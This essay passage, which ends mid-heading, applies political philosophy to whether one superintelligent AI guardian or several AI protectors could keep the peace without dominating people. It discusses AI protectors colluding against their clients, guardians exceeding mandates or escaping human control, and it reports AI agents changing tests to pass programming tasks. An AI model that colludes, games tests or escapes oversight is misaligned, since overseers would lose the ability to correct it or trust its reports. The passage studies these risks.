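In his 2019 report on comprehensive AI services, Drexler proposed using many specialised systems, each with a bounded task, much as a translation program only translates the next piece of text. Some of these systems would provide security. Drexler thought that a world that already had superintelligent security services could withstand a rogue agent that appeared later, and that anyone tempted to seize power would face others with equally advanced tools. He also argued that systems with fixed functions cannot negotiate or adapt to one another's purposes, so people could use one to check another without the two colluding.

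Developers have since built general-purpose agents that can plan and negotiate, so Drexler's report now reads as a design people could still choose rather than a description of where the industry went. A security service that could outwit a superintelligent attacker might need the flexibility that makes collusion possible. The deterrence Drexler described also depends on nobody getting far ahead. A country that made a large advance in computer hardware and kept it secret could turn the same services against everyone else.

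Another way to have several protectors is to give each watchman its own territory. Anarchists want agencies that compete for customers on the same street, and this arrangement would not provide that. People who distrusted their watchman would have to move, and it might not let them. Cowen says that small agencies each controlling a district would resemble the Swiss confederacy, which is smaller than a united Europe but is still a government. The watchmen would also face one another like Hobbes's kings, with no authority above them. Since a pathogen released in one territory could spread to all the others, each watchman would have a reason to interfere in its neighbours' laboratories.

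Neyman's alternative of separate American and Chinese watchmen could work more like Rothbard's mutual inspection if each oversaw the other, examining its training and reporting breaches. With two watchmen, neither government would have to rely on a single system that might contain a back door hidden by its rival.

With only two watchmen, however, no third one could arbitrate or come to a victim's aid. Cowen and Sutter describe a confrontation between two agencies in which each would most like to press its claim while the other backs down, and both would suffer most from a fight. In either stable outcome, one agency backs down, and which one does may depend on strength rather than on who was wronged.

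Two watchmen could also collude more easily than six agencies. In the example with five agencies, each could leave the boycott to the other four, but in a pair each knows that the agreement fails without it. If the watchmen could verify each other's promises well enough to keep the peace, they could also rely on a promise to share power and ignore both governments. People might restrict communication between the watchmen, but this would also make it harder for the watchmen to settle a crisis.

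### What AI changes

Caplan listed several conditions that make a network strong enough to enforce a cartel, and judged that human protective agencies would meet few of them. AI systems that guard against cyberattacks and engineered diseases might meet more.

| Condition that strengthens a network | Human agencies, according to Caplan | AI protectors |
|---|---|---|
| Members deal with one another constantly | No, most crime is local | Yes, these attacks cross borders |
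| Members handle many small, similar cases | No, crimes are few and varied | Cyberattacks are frequent, but catastrophes are rare |
| The network owns something that members need | Very little | Perhaps data on threats, or the means to inspect training |
| Members have to design their rules | No, custom supplies most of them | Yes, no such customs exist |
| Members depend on the network for all their business | No, they also patrol and guard buildings | No, AI companies sell many other services |
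| Members can detect cheating cheaply | No | Perhaps, if the systems can inspect one another |

Someone could therefore agree with Caplan about human agencies and still expect AI protectors to form a cartel.

AI systems are easy to copy, which could either speed up a monopoly or prevent one. A human agency has to recruit and train guards before it can take on many new clients, while an AI company can run more copies of its system as soon as it has the computers, so the best protector could take over a market very quickly. But if its developer published its weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned, rivals could run the same system. Copying also makes it harder to count protectors. Ten companies that run the same model share its flaws, and the copies might cooperate with one another against the companies' customers. If the number of final judges matters most, as Cowen holds,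 the ten companies might count as one protector.

Whether several protectors could coexist also depends on how far ahead the leader is. Their models' scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability, don't show who would win a fight. A rival with an equally good model but a hundredth of the computers would be much weaker. A lead in months doesn't show the difference in power either, because that depends on how fast capability grows. A three-month lead makes the leader about 1.4 times as capable if capability, measured in some useful way, doubles every six months, but 8 times as capable if it doubles every month.

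A large enough lead would remove Friedman's reason for arbitration. In the dispute over 100, suppose one agency now has a 99 per cent chance of winning a fight and would spend only 1 on it. It expects to gain 98 by fighting but still only 45 from the arbitrator. Peace would then depend on the stronger agency's restraint. In his exchange with Cowen, Friedman wrote that restraints "interior to the men with guns" are essentially what prevents military coups. For AI protectors, these restraints would be whatever dispositions their developers had managed to train into them.

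It also matters whether attack or defence takes more resources. If defence takes fewer, a weaker protector can hold out against a stronger one, and exclusion from a network does it less harm. If attack takes fewer, protectors have the reason Hobbes gave for striking first. This may vary by weapon, so a protector might keep its own computers safe from any rival but be unable to save its clients from an engineered disease.

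Competition corrects an agency's mistakes only when its customers survive them. Customers can leave an agency that fails to stop burglars, but if it fails to stop a pandemic, they may die before they can switch. Preventing a pandemic also benefits people who haven't paid for it, so competing firms would probably spend too little on prevention.

### Evidence for one protector or several

Developers could test some of this before anyone builds a guardian. They could pit AI systems a known number of months apart against each other, attacking and defending the same computer networks, first with equal computing power and then with unequal. If a system six months behind could usually protect its clients at a reasonable cost, several protectors might be able to coexist, at least as far as cyberattacks are concerned. If it nearly always lost, a balance between protectors would probably last only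 until one got far enough ahead.

Researchers could also have AI systems oversee one another and reward them for hiding each other's breaches. If Cowen is right, the systems that are best at keeping agreements should also be the best at colluding. They should compare copies of one model with models built independently by different companies. If the independent models kept reporting each other even when they lost rewards by doing so, the case for several protectors would be stronger. But a system might behave well only because it recognised the test, so evidence of collusion would be more informative than evidence of honesty.

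Starting with several protectors may also be an easier mistake to correct than starting with one. Several protectors could later hand their power to one, while a single guardian might refuse to give up its monopoly. That is a reason to begin with several, unless the evidence shows that a war between them, or a catastrophe none of them prevented, would be much more likely than a disastrous failure by a single guardian.

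## The republican objection that a guardian dominates even when it keeps to its mandate

Republicans object that the guardian dominates everyone under its power even if it never exceeds its mandate, whereas anarchists object to its monopoly on force.

Locke made an early version of the objection against defenders of absolute monarchy, who held that people need a ruler above the law to stop them from harming one another. He replied that nobody is so foolish as to guard against polecats and foxes but "think it safety, to be devoured by lions".

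Locke granted that an absolute ruler may keep good order and give his subjects courts for their quarrels with one another. But he thought such a ruler may do this only because he profits from their work, as a farmer stops his animals from fighting because he lives off their labor. No court can judge between the subjects and the ruler, so Locke concluded that they are still in a state of nature with him. They are worse off than people with no government, because the ruler denies them even the right to judge and defend their own case. Locke thought one man who commands 100,000 others is more dangerous than 100,000 men acting separately, since his will is no better than theirs and his force is 100,000 times greater. By this reasoning, a guardian that ended every war would still leave each person in a state of nature with the guardian.

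### Consent, trust and resistance

Locke based authority on consent because he thought people are naturally free and equal, so nobody is born under another's rule. But he thought even consent can't make a ruler absolute, because nobody can hand over more power than they have, and nobody has arbitrary power even over their own life. People can only lend a government power, in what Locke called a trust, to protect their lives, liberties and possessions. A government that turns its power against that purpose forfeits it, and the people may set up a new one. If the people and their rulers disagree about whether this has happened, no judge on earth has authority over both, so the people must decide for themselves whether to "appeal to heaven", which in practice means taking up arms.

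Locke thought people would put up with many mistakes and bad laws before they rebelled. But the right to resist was also useful in quiet times, because it warned rulers of the danger of abusing their power.

People would still have this right to resist an enforcer that nobody could overthrow, but the right would no longer deter the enforcer. Locke said that the children of a conquered people may renew their parents' appeal until they recover what their parents lost. If the guardian kept growing stronger, the children's chances would be worse than their parents'. People would therefore have to use the right before anyone switched the guardian on. Locke's theory allows this, since he thought people may resist tyranny while it is still only a plan. But they would first have to recognize the plan as tyranny, which is hard when it lists only a few peaceful duties.

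Locke also repeated an old saying that the reigns of good princes are the most dangerous to liberty. People let a good prince go beyond the law because he does it for their benefit, and his successors then claim a right to the same freedom. Even if a guardian never has a successor, its makers might update it. People who had stopped watching a well-behaved version could find it hard to object to the next one.

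### The kindly master

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit has developed the republican complaint into a theory of freedom. On the liberal view that Isaiah Berlin made famous, people are free to the extent that nobody interferes with their choices. Pettit thinks this view misses something the ancient Romans understood. In an interview with Persuasion, he recalls their image of a slave with a kindly, gentle master. Nobody interferes with the slave, but he does as he likes only because his master lets him, so the Romans did not count him as free.

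*Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) defines interfering with a choice as removing an option, replacing it (by attaching a penalty, for example), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do one of these things. Someone dominates a choice when they have the power to interfere in it more or less at will. They dominate the person, and not just the choice, when that power extends to basic liberties such as speaking, moving house or making contracts. Pettit thinks people have enough protection when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

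| | Somebody interferes | Nobody interferes |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody has the power to interfere at will | A slave whose master beats him | A slave whose master is kind |
| Those affected control the power | A citizen who pays a tax under a law that citizens control | A citizen whom the law leaves alone |

If freedom is non-interference, the kind master's slave is free and the taxpayer is not. Defining freedom as non-domination reverses both judgments.

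Critics say that Pettit's theory implies that domination is almost everywhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) gives the examples of a gentle giant who could overpower any neighbour and a carer who could infect a wound instead of cleaning it. One answer is that a power to interfere counts only if its holder could use it without risking punishment. Most giants and carers then dominate nobody, because the law would punish them for interfering. A guardian would still count as dominating, because nobody would be strong enough to punish it.

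### Sparrow's argument against a friendly superintelligence

In 2023 the philosopher Robert Sparrow applied Pettit's theory to a superintelligence that wishes people well. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had said that if people were lucky, such machines might keep them as pets. Sparrow replied that a pet with a kind owner is still a pet. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out the argument in numbered steps, which come to this:

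1. People should want to be free.
2. If they should want to be free, they should not want anything to dominate them.
3. Anything that can interfere in their choices at will dominates them.
4. A friendly superintelligence could interfere in their choices at will.
5. So people should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

Most of the dispute is about step 4. A friendly machine might interfere only when doing so was good for people, but Sparrow says that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. The machine might ask people what they wanted before it acted, but they could not make it listen. Sparrow thinks the ultimate check on a government is its citizens' ability to overthrow it, and they could not overthrow a superintelligence. Even if its makers could guarantee that it would never want to harm anyone, it would still be able to harm people if it wanted to.

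Sparrow concludes that people would remain free only if the machine could not act against their interests. He doubts that anyone could build such a superintelligence, or that it would count as an agent.

### Luck's reply

Luck grants that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people but asks whether Sparrow's argument proves too much. A perfectly good and all-powerful God could also interfere at will, and nobody could overthrow him or meet him as an equal. Anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should also hope that God does not exist. Luck thinks people who reject that conclusion should change step 1. They should want what Luck calls optimal freedom, which is as much freedom as possible while something can still intervene when intervening is right.

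To support the change, Luck describes two futures in which humanity, corrupted by luxury, decides to attack every alien civilisation that might become a threat. In the first, a superintelligence that cannot act against human interests lets the attack happen, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the second, a superintelligence that can act against human interests stops the attack. Luck thinks the second future is clearly better, even though its superintelligence dominates humanity. Luck also cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should have some dominating power over their children because children could not get proper care without it.

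The two futures show that it can be good for something to be able to stop humanity. But republicans already believe this about individuals and governments, which is why they want laws. Humanity dominates its victims in the first future, so a republican can object to that future without changing step 1. Luck needs a case in which only an uncontrolled power could prevent the wrong. The story assumes such a case, because no human institution in it can stop the attack.

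The comparison with parents is weaker. Locke accepted parental power but held that it ends when the child can reason, whereas a superintelligence's power over adults might never end. Luck admits that adults are not vulnerable in the way children are, and uses the example only to show that domination is sometimes permissible.

Luck concludes that if a friendly superintelligence were the right kind of agent, the loss of freedom would not make it bad. This goes too far, because a loss of freedom may be worth accepting and still be a loss, as when a patient gives up a leg to save their life. Sparrow and Luck therefore differ mainly over what could make that loss worth accepting. Luck is not confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent, and people under its power would have no safe way to find out.

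Luck's example suits a limited guardian better than a general caretaker, because the machine in the second future prevents a war of aggression. If preventing catastrophes of that size required an uncontrolled power, people would have a reason to accept one for that purpose, but not to let it intervene at its own discretion.

### What a mandate does to the power

Sparrow and Luck both discuss a machine that looks after human interests in general, while a guardian would have far fewer duties. Narrower duties would not by themselves prevent domination, which depends on what the guardian is able to do rather than what it is allowed to do. A guardian able to disarm any country could also close newspapers or decide elections. If it left these things alone only because it chose to, people would depend on its will for a free press, as a slave depends on a kind master for a free afternoon.

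Defenders of a guardian might reply that it would dominate only aggressors, since everyone would know it acted against nobody else. The political scientist Ian Shapiro describes a playground bully who could beat up any smaller child but is known to beat up only black children. Many people would say he dominates only the black children. The black children are certainly much worse off, but the white children are safe only while his prejudices stay the same. Peaceful people under a guardian would likewise be safe only while its idea of aggression stayed the same.

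A guardian that was incapable of breaking its mandate might not dominate people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pettit holds that self-restraint does not reduce domination, and that something outside the powerful agent has to remove the option of interfering. By this standard, a guardian that kept to its mandate out of goodwill would still dominate people. But Pettit allows an exception for an inner constraint that disables the agent, as a deep-seated neurosis might. Sparrow doubts whether a machine constrained in this way would be an agent. Luck helps to answer this doubt, since most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun and are still agents.

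Even an unbreakable mandate may only move the uncontrolled power to someone else.

| How the mandate works | Who could interfere at will |
|---|---|
| The guardian could break it but does not want to | The guardian |
| The guardian cannot break it but decides what it means | The guardian, wherever the meaning is unclear |
| The guardian cannot break it, but the drafters can rewrite it | The drafters |
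| Nobody can break or rewrite it, and its meaning is always clear | Nobody now, but the drafters could when they wrote it |
| The guardian cannot break it, and everyone it affects has an equal share in controlling it | Nobody, if that control is effective |

A mandate that nobody could rewrite seems to pass Pettit's test, because no living agent could interfere at will. But people would live permanently under a few drafters' choices and could not correct a mistake. Sparrow warns that making a machine's motives unchangeable makes its idea of people's interests more likely to drift from theirs.

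Republicans disagree about whether the people subject to a rule must also control it. The political theorist Frank Lovett argued in his earlier work that publicly known and reliably enforced rules are enough to prevent domination. He imagined a powerful group that agrees to write down its privileges and let independent judges enforce them. The rules still favour the group, but its members can no longer treat others as they please. Lovett accepted that even apartheid might have stopped being a system of domination if officials had strictly followed explicit rules, although it would still have been oppressive.

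On Lovett's earlier view, a guardian that reliably kept to a public mandate would dominate nobody, even if two governments had written the mandate to suit themselves. On Pettit's view, it could still dominate everyone who had no share in controlling it. The disagreement is partly about the word "domination", since Lovett could still call the mandate unjust. But Pettit's account better explains why people might object to a guardian whose rules were predictable and even fairly good.

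### Control that would satisfy Pettit

Republicans also have a reason to want a guardian. Pettit thinks that without laws the strong dominate the weak even when the strong happen to be kind, so people need a state to take this power away. Countries without nuclear weapons already depend on the restraint of governments they do not control. A guardian could end that dependence, but people would then need protection from the guardian.

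Pettit discusses three kinds of power that a state might use to dominate its citizens. With corralling power, it can force people to live under it or stop them from leaving. Pettit does not blame states for everyone having to live under one, because he thinks history made this unavoidable. This excuse would not cover a worldwide guardian, since somebody would have deliberately built it to leave no way out. The watchmen that Forethought describes would even travel with people who left for another star.

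A state with discriminatory power can treat similar cases differently. Pettit's remedy is general, stable and public laws, probably with independent courts. The exception for Taiwan that Neyman reluctantly considers would fail the requirement that laws be general, because the guardian would protect other populations from invasion but not Taiwan's.

A state with discretionary power can impose whatever laws it likes, as long as they apply to everyone. To prevent this, Pettit wants citizens to share control over who governs, and to be able to contest decisions in the courts, in the media and on the streets. They have enough control when even those who lose have good reason to think that the decision was just tough luck. Suppose a guardian closed a laboratory in Brazil. The staff might be angry, but they should have good reason to believe that the same rule would have closed a similar laboratory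 in California, and that Brazilians had as much say over the rule as Californians did. If only Washington and Beijing had agreed on the mandate, the staff would have no reason to believe that Brazilians had an equal say.

The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Niko Kolodny object that a people strong enough to control its state could itself dominate any individual. A world assembly that could give a guardian any order would be a frightening example. Pettit replies that the people can be more like a team of lifeguards, who have ready responses to a few situations, than a body that can make any plan it chooses. Citizens can vote, sue and protest, but none of these procedures lets them jointly target one person. This suggests that people should be able to object to a guardian's decisions, and perhaps to retire it, without being able to direct its force against anyone they choose.

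A guardian could not easily be a lifeguard in this sense, because to stop inventive attackers it would have to make new plans for situations its designers had not foreseen. Pettit adds that even lifeguards would dominate swimmers if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim. A guardian with unlimited power to decide which laboratories were safe would dominate scientists in the same way, however narrow its mandate.

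A guardian might not depend on staff who could refuse its orders. Popular control would therefore satisfy Pettit only if the guardian could not disregard it, or if people could still stop the guardian.

### Ruling without a covenant

Hobbes describes a kind of rule that needs no consent. His human sovereign rules by a covenant that subjects make with one another. But in chapter 31 of *Leviathan*, *Of the Kingdome of God by Nature*, Hobbes says that God has a right to rule because his power is irresistible, not because people owe him gratitude for creating them.

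According to Hobbes, everyone in the state of nature has a right to everything, including a right to rule everyone else. People give up that right because none of them is strong enough to use it. An irresistibly strong man would have had no reason to give it up, and he could have ruled and defended everyone "according to his own discretion". So the covenant is a remedy for people who are roughly equal, and a being far stronger than everyone else does not need it. Such a being would not even need the submission that Hobbes requires from conquered people. It could also make the innocent suffer. Hobbes notes that when Job asks why God has afflicted him, God answers by pointing to his power, not to any sin of Job's.

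A guardian set up by treaty would at first resemble the sovereign by covenant, since people would create it by agreement. But if it did not depend on people's strength, it would need the agreement only until it was running. After that it would be more like Hobbes's God, because people could cancel the treaty without weakening the guardian.

One difference is that people would have given the guardian its power and could have refused to. Another is that if the guardian silently disabled weapons, it would control people without ruling them in Hobbes's sense. He thought a true king governs by commands that his subjects know, backed by rewards and punishments.

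Few people today think strength alone gives anyone a right to rule. If it doesn't, a guardian too strong to resist would still need people's consent, even though it could do without their obedience.

### Whose consent a treaty would express

The United States and China together have roughly a fifth of the world's people. A treaty between their governments would express the consent of those governments, and perhaps indirectly that of American voters, but not that of anyone in Nigeria or Brazil. Adding more major powers would help, but most countries would still have no part in the agreement.

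Locke's theory also raises a doubt about whether governments could consent to a guardian on behalf of their citizens. He allowed governments to make war, peace and alliances, so they could probably agree to a guardian that only enforced a fixed peace treaty. But he held that a legislature may not transfer its power to make laws, because the people have only delegated that power to it. A guardian that interpreted an unclear mandate for the whole world would in effect be making law, so by Locke's standard the citizens themselves would have to approve it.

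A referendum in every country would come closer to real consent, but it would not be enough for Locke. He thought a majority could decide for people who had already joined a society, but that each person had to agree to join. He also held that people are not bound to a government just because they were born under it. He did count living in a country as tacit consent to its laws, but this means little when people have nowhere else to go.

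Locke thought that people who form a society do not wrong those who stay out, because they leave them as free as before. A guardian against engineered diseases could not leave everyone outside it that free, since a single laboratory beyond its control might be enough to cause a pandemic. It would have to restrict some people who had never agreed to it, so its defenders would need an argument that does not depend on consent, such as Nozick's claim that people may forbid dangerous activities if they compensate those they disadvantage.

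## What keeps an enforcer within its limits

Even if everyone agreed to a guardian, that would not stop it from doing more than they had agreed to. Theorists of government have mostly relied on rulers' need for other people's help, and on rules such as constitutions, to restrain human rulers. Both restraints often fail, and a superintelligence might not need anyone's help.

### Rulers who need their subjects

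The Scottish philosopher David Hume was surprised at how easily a few people govern the many. In *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741), he argued that force is always on the side of the governed, so rulers have only opinion to support them. People obey because they think the government has a right to rule or because they think they gain from it. Hume applied this even to military despots. A sultan of Egypt might drive his ordinary subjects like animals, but he had to lead the soldiers who did the driving "like men, by their opinion". By the same reasoning, the sultan needed his soldiers' goodwill much more than his farmers', so a ruler's dependence on opinion may protect only a few people.

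Hobbes wanted a sovereign whose power did not depend on his subjects' continuing approval. The philosopher Jean Hampton, in *Hobbes and the Social Contract Tradition* (1986), argued that Hobbes's own premises rule this out. His subjects keep the right to save their lives, and they judge for themselves when obedience endangers them. The sovereign's power comes from their willingness to carry out his orders, including orders to punish one another, so he rules only while enough of them continue to obey. This makes him more like an agent they have hired than a master. Dismissing him is still difficult. A soldier who disobeys alone may be shot, so each waits for others to disobey first.

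Hobbes thought a king's dependence on his subjects was an advantage of monarchy. In chapter 19 of *Leviathan*, he argues that no king can be rich, glorious or secure if his subjects are poor, contemptible or too weak to fight their enemies. A king therefore gains from general prosperity, while a corrupt member of a ruling assembly may gain more from treachery or civil war.

The economist Mancur Olson used a similar idea to explain why bandits become kings. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), he compared roving bandits, who take everything and move on, with a "stationary bandit", who settles in one place and keeps other thieves out. People who expect roving bandits produce little, because they will lose whatever they make. The stationary bandit does better by taking a regular share and leaving people a reason to work.

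Suppose a bandit rules a district that would produce 100 a year without taxes, and each percentage point of tax reduces output by 1. A tax of 90 per cent leaves output at 10 and raises 9. A tax of 50 per cent leaves output at 50 and raises 25, the most any rate can raise. At that rate the bandit also has a reason to pay for roads and police, because he collects half of whatever they add to output. But he will build a road only if it adds more than 2 for every 1 he spends, although the district as a whole would gain from any road that added more than 1. If he expects to lose power soon, next year's taxes matter less to him and he behaves more like a roving bandit.

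Self-interest gives a ruler a reason not to ruin his subjects, but it doesn't confine him to the duties of a minimal state. Olson's bandit takes half of what people produce, and he would censor or spy on them whenever that benefited him.

### Buchanan's referee

The American economist James Buchanan hoped that constitutional rules could keep a government to a narrower task. In *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), he distinguished between two roles of the state. The productive state supplies public goods, and citizens choose which ones through a legislature. The protective state enforces rights that people have already agreed on and has no say over what those rights are.

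The book's fourth chapter, *Constitutional Contract*, compares the protective state to a referee. Two boys agree on how to divide their marbles and want to play a game. Each knows the other will be tempted to cheat, so they appoint a referee, tell him the rules and ask him to enforce them. If he also decided who owned which marbles, he would be doing more than enforcing their agreement.

Larger groups have more need of an outside enforcer. Two people may keep an agreement because each expects the other to retaliate. But in a community of a hundred, if B steals from A, the other 98 gain little by punishing B themselves. Buchanan therefore expected the community to hire an outside enforcer to punish every offender.

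Buchanan's ideal enforcer is much like a machine. It is "conceptually external" to the people who made the agreement, and it determines whether someone has broken a rule and applies the penalty without weighing benefits against costs. Ideally, Buchanan wrote, enforcement "might be mechanically programmed in advance of law violation". He was describing the state's role, not proposing an actual machine, and he added that laws contain ambiguities and that real enforcement is not purely mechanical. He also saw "no obvious and effective means" of constraining an enforcer strong enough to use force on lawbreakers.

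The epigraph of *The Limits of Liberty* quotes Buchanan's teacher Frank Knight, who questioned whether a society held together only by outside force is a society in the moral sense. People who had relied on a guardian for generations might lose the habit of keeping the peace without one.

In a later chapter, *The Threat of Leviathan*, Buchanan warned that democracy may become "its own Leviathan" unless it has constitutional limits and someone enforces them, though his critics doubted that anyone could enforce them.

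### Why a minimal state grows

The economist Anthony de Jasay considered it wishful thinking to expect a constitution to restrain a state. Econlib's *Can a Constitution Limit the State* (2025) treats his dispute with Buchanan as the classic version of the question and concludes that American constitutional history has not refuted de Jasay.

Jasay argued in *The State* that a state that monopolises law enforcement can always release itself from its constitution. Writers often compare a constitution to the ropes that held Ulysses to the mast, but Jasay replied that only Ulysses's shipmates could untie him. He preferred to compare the state to a lady who wears a chastity belt to reassure her absent husband but hangs the key on her own bedpost.

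Jasay argues that a constitutional court does not solve the problem. If the court is part of the state, it will probably come to share the state's aims, and if it is outside, the state can coerce or replace it. When France's Socialists nationalised the banks and most large industrial companies in 1981, he wrote, everyone understood that the constitutional council might not survive if it rejected the bill. Dividing a government into branches does little to help, because the legislature and the courts do not have separate armies, even though their functions are separate.

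In Cato Unbound's *Government, Bound or Unbound?* (2008), Jasay explained why governments would want to escape their limits. Politicians gain power by bidding for supporters, whom they can pay with other people's money. Suppose 100 voters each own 10. A party that favours a minimal state offers them only protection. A rival can promise 51 of them everything the other 49 own, which comes to 490, or about 9.6 each. A coalition of 60 would be safer but could take only 400, or about 6.7 each. Either offer beats the minimal state's for most voters. Replying to critics in *The Possibility of Limited Government* (2008), Jasay called such voting rules "a standing invitation to potential winners" to combine against the rest.

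Jasay accepted that circumstances sometimes restrain a government. Public spending was about 55 per cent of GDP in France and Scandinavia but only about 35 per cent in the United States. He suggested that one reason for the difference was campaign finance, since American politicians raise much of their money from rich donors, who tend to dislike redistribution. If he was right, American government was smaller partly because its politicians depended on these donors, and not only because of its constitution.

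Some of Jasay's critics thought he was too pessimistic. The legal scholar Randy Barnett, in Cato Unbound's *Is Limited Government Possible?* (2008), pointed out that American governments still observe some limits, and that Congress and the states have not tried to use all the power the Supreme Court would probably allow them. The political scientist Michael Munger, in *Can an Omnipotent Government Make a Rock Bigger Than It Can Lift?* (2008), objected to Jasay's complaint that theorists ignore rulers' incentives, arguing that these incentives are central to the modern economic study of politics.

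Barnett's examples show that limits can hold but don't establish why. If officials stay within their limits because voters, donors or soldiers would otherwise desert them, those limits depend on officials needing other people. They might not restrain a guardian that doesn't need such support.

In "The Capitalist State", the opening chapter of his book, Jasay asked what kind of state would choose to stay minimal. It would have to find "its satisfactions elsewhere than in governing", perhaps in watching rare butterflies. It would stay in office only to keep out people who wanted to do more with the state's power, and it would leave them few tools if they ever got in. He thought real states only remotely resembled this.

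A guardian might come closer if engineers could build one with no ambition beyond its mandate and no supporters to reward, since politicians' bids would not tempt it. But it would have to leave powerful tools for a successor, because it would need enough force to suppress every rival superintelligence. Anyone who captured or altered the guardian would control that force, much as the Jacobins and Napoleon took over the centralised administration that the French kings had built.

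The philosopher Hartmut Kliemt, discussing Jasay's book, asks whether a state could preserve freedom if it had the even narrower task of only defending society against the threat of an expanding state. A guardian with this task would still need enough force to defeat any government it might have to restrain, so the narrower task would not make it less able to exceed its limits.

### How protection can erode liberty

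In Jasay's account, the state grows because somebody benefits from its growth. The economist Christopher Coyne argues that people can lose their liberty to protection even when nobody involved has bad motives. In *The Protective State* (2016), he identifies five channels: interpretation of open-ended rules, institutional changes that stay within the rules, centralisation of power, the growth of skills that make coercion easier, and the accumulation of equipment that does the same.

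*The Militarization of U.S. Domestic Policing* describes how the United States tried to keep the work of soldiers separate from that of the police, but the separation failed, and the long wars on drugs and terror accelerated the militarisation of policing. Coyne's *Police State, U.S.A* begins with the economist Friedrich Hayek's warning that people who have taken emergency powers can easily make sure the emergency continues.

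A guardian's mandate would still need interpretation. For example, it is unclear whether a mandate to prevent large-scale aggression covers a naval blockade or a cyberattack that cuts off power to hospitals. A machine might interpret the mandate more consistently than a series of human judges would, but it would also repeat any mistake in its interpretation everywhere.

A guardian could also expand its powers without breaking its mandate, as a government can obey its constitution while creating new agencies, special courts and emergency powers. The guardian could write new software, run more copies of itself or buy companies. Designers could forbid most such changes if they gave up some of the guardian's strength, but Neyman wants his watchman to keep improving itself to stay ahead of its rivals.

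Centralisation would be a worse problem with a superintelligent guardian than with a government. Governments usually gather power gradually, and provinces, churches and courts can slow them down. A guardian would start with overwhelming force under a single system's control, so there would be no gradual change to warn people.

An enforcer can exceed its limits as its coercive skills grow, and a machine would weaken this channel more than any other. Police and soldiers who learn to run informers or control crowds may take those skills into other jobs and look for chances to use them. A guardian would have no officers seeking promotion. But its skills would be in software, so a thief who copied it might acquire in a day skills that a secret police force takes decades to learn.

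The equipment would be more dangerous than any existing government's. Besides the surveillance that worries Forethought, it would include weapons able to disarm anyone.

In their introduction to *Buchanan's Tensions* (2018), Peter Boettke and Solomon Stein write that, if Coyne is right, constitutions might only postpone the loss of liberty. Postponing it is worth a great deal if people will eventually be able to replace their government, but less under a guardian that might last indefinitely.

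### An enforcer that needs nobody

A human ruler depends on soldiers, taxpayers and clerks, who can refuse to cooperate. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, argues that capable AI and humanoid robots could end this dependence. A country's economic output and military power would no longer depend on the size of its population. Elites would then have less reason to support public education, or a basic income for people who lost their jobs to machines.

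Carvalho presents this as a catastrophic possibility, not the most likely outcome, and worries mainly about the people who control AI systems. He also mentions that rifles moved power in the other direction in nineteenth-century Japan, where conscripted peasants armed with them could defeat highly skilled samurai. Robot soldiers would make ordinary people less useful to rulers, reversing the effect of rifles.

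*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about whole societies. Governments and economies serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. If AI gradually replaced these contributions, people could lose influence even if no AI system tried to seize power.

Olson's bandit left the district to its inhabitants because their taxes earned him 25 a year. If machines could use the same land and electricity to produce 80 for him, he would gain 55 by driving the people out. A guardian might have no interest in wealth, but then people would have to rely on its mandate for protection, because it would not need their taxes.

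Dependence restrains even rulers with bad intentions. In another essay, Hume advised people designing a constitution to suppose every man "a knave" and arrange its checks accordingly. People building a guardian that depends on nobody can't follow this advice, because they have to trust it to have the dispositions they intended.

The guardian might become independent of people gradually. At first it would still need chip factories, power stations and repair crews, and people might try to keep it dependent by spreading its computers across several countries, each able to cut off the electricity. This would work only until the guardian could supply itself or force the workers to continue. It would also weaken the guardian from the start, because a government planning an invasion could threaten to cut off its electricity if it interfered. Neyman's watchman, which would earn its own resources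 and keep growing stronger, would probably soon escape this kind of control.

### A mandate built into the machine

Defenders of a guardian can reply that dependence matters for human rulers because nobody can redesign a ruler's mind, whereas engineers could build a mandate into a machine and inspect the result before giving it any power.

MacIntosh (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, makes a related case for automating law enforcement. Human officials can be biased, tired or weak-willed, and a well-designed machine would be none of these. Its designers would have human failings too, but they could work without the pressure of an emergency, and colleagues, overseers and groups with different interests could check their work. In one of MacIntosh's examples, a country wants to arm one side in a civil war but fears that its allies would use the weapons for revenge.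 It might do better to send autonomous weapons it had programmed itself.

Engineers can also test a machine more thoroughly than they can test a human official, because they can run copies of it through a million simulated crises.

However, MacIntosh recognises that law may be a continuing argument about how to interpret ambiguous rules. MacIntosh suggests that a machine judge could still choose at random among plausible interpretations and then find precedents to support its choice. The results might be good enough, because human law is often no more precise than that. But few governments would let a guardian choose at random between two plausible readings of its mandate if one of them meant disarming their country.

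MacIntosh also argues that anyone who fully understands law knows that breaking it is sometimes right, so blind obedience would be a failure. This raises again the difficulty Hobbes illustrated with Salamis, because a guardian free to make exceptions would be under little restraint.

An AI enforcer would also be hard to inspect, because developers train today's most capable AI systems rather than program them line by line, and what the systems learn is spread across a vast number of weights. A developer can write down a mandate and train a system to follow it, but nobody can yet find the mandate in the weights and check it the way a lawyer checks a clause in a statute. Evidence that a system will keep to its mandate therefore comes largely from its behaviour.

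### How well AI systems keep to their instructions

AI agents do not always follow their instructions. Testers have caught some cheating on programming tasks, for example by changing the tests meant to check their work. If developers could train some systems to cheat much less often than others, that would give some support to the hope of training a guardian to keep to its mandate.

But even a low rate of cheating would be too high for a guardian. If a system has an independent 1 per cent chance of cheating on each task, it has about a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 tasks without cheating. Rates measured in tests may also differ from those in ordinary work, and a guardian's work would not be ordinary, since exceeding its mandate might often be the easiest way to prevent an attack.

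Testing can reveal failures, but showing that they are extremely rare takes an enormous number of tests. If a system passes all of *n* independent tests, one can say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Passing a thousand tests therefore supports a claim that the rate is below about 3 in 1,000, and showing that it is below one in a million requires about 3 million tests. The tests also have to resemble the guardian's real work, and no simulation can fully reproduce a situation in which the guardian really is stronger than everyone else.

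### What a proof about software shows

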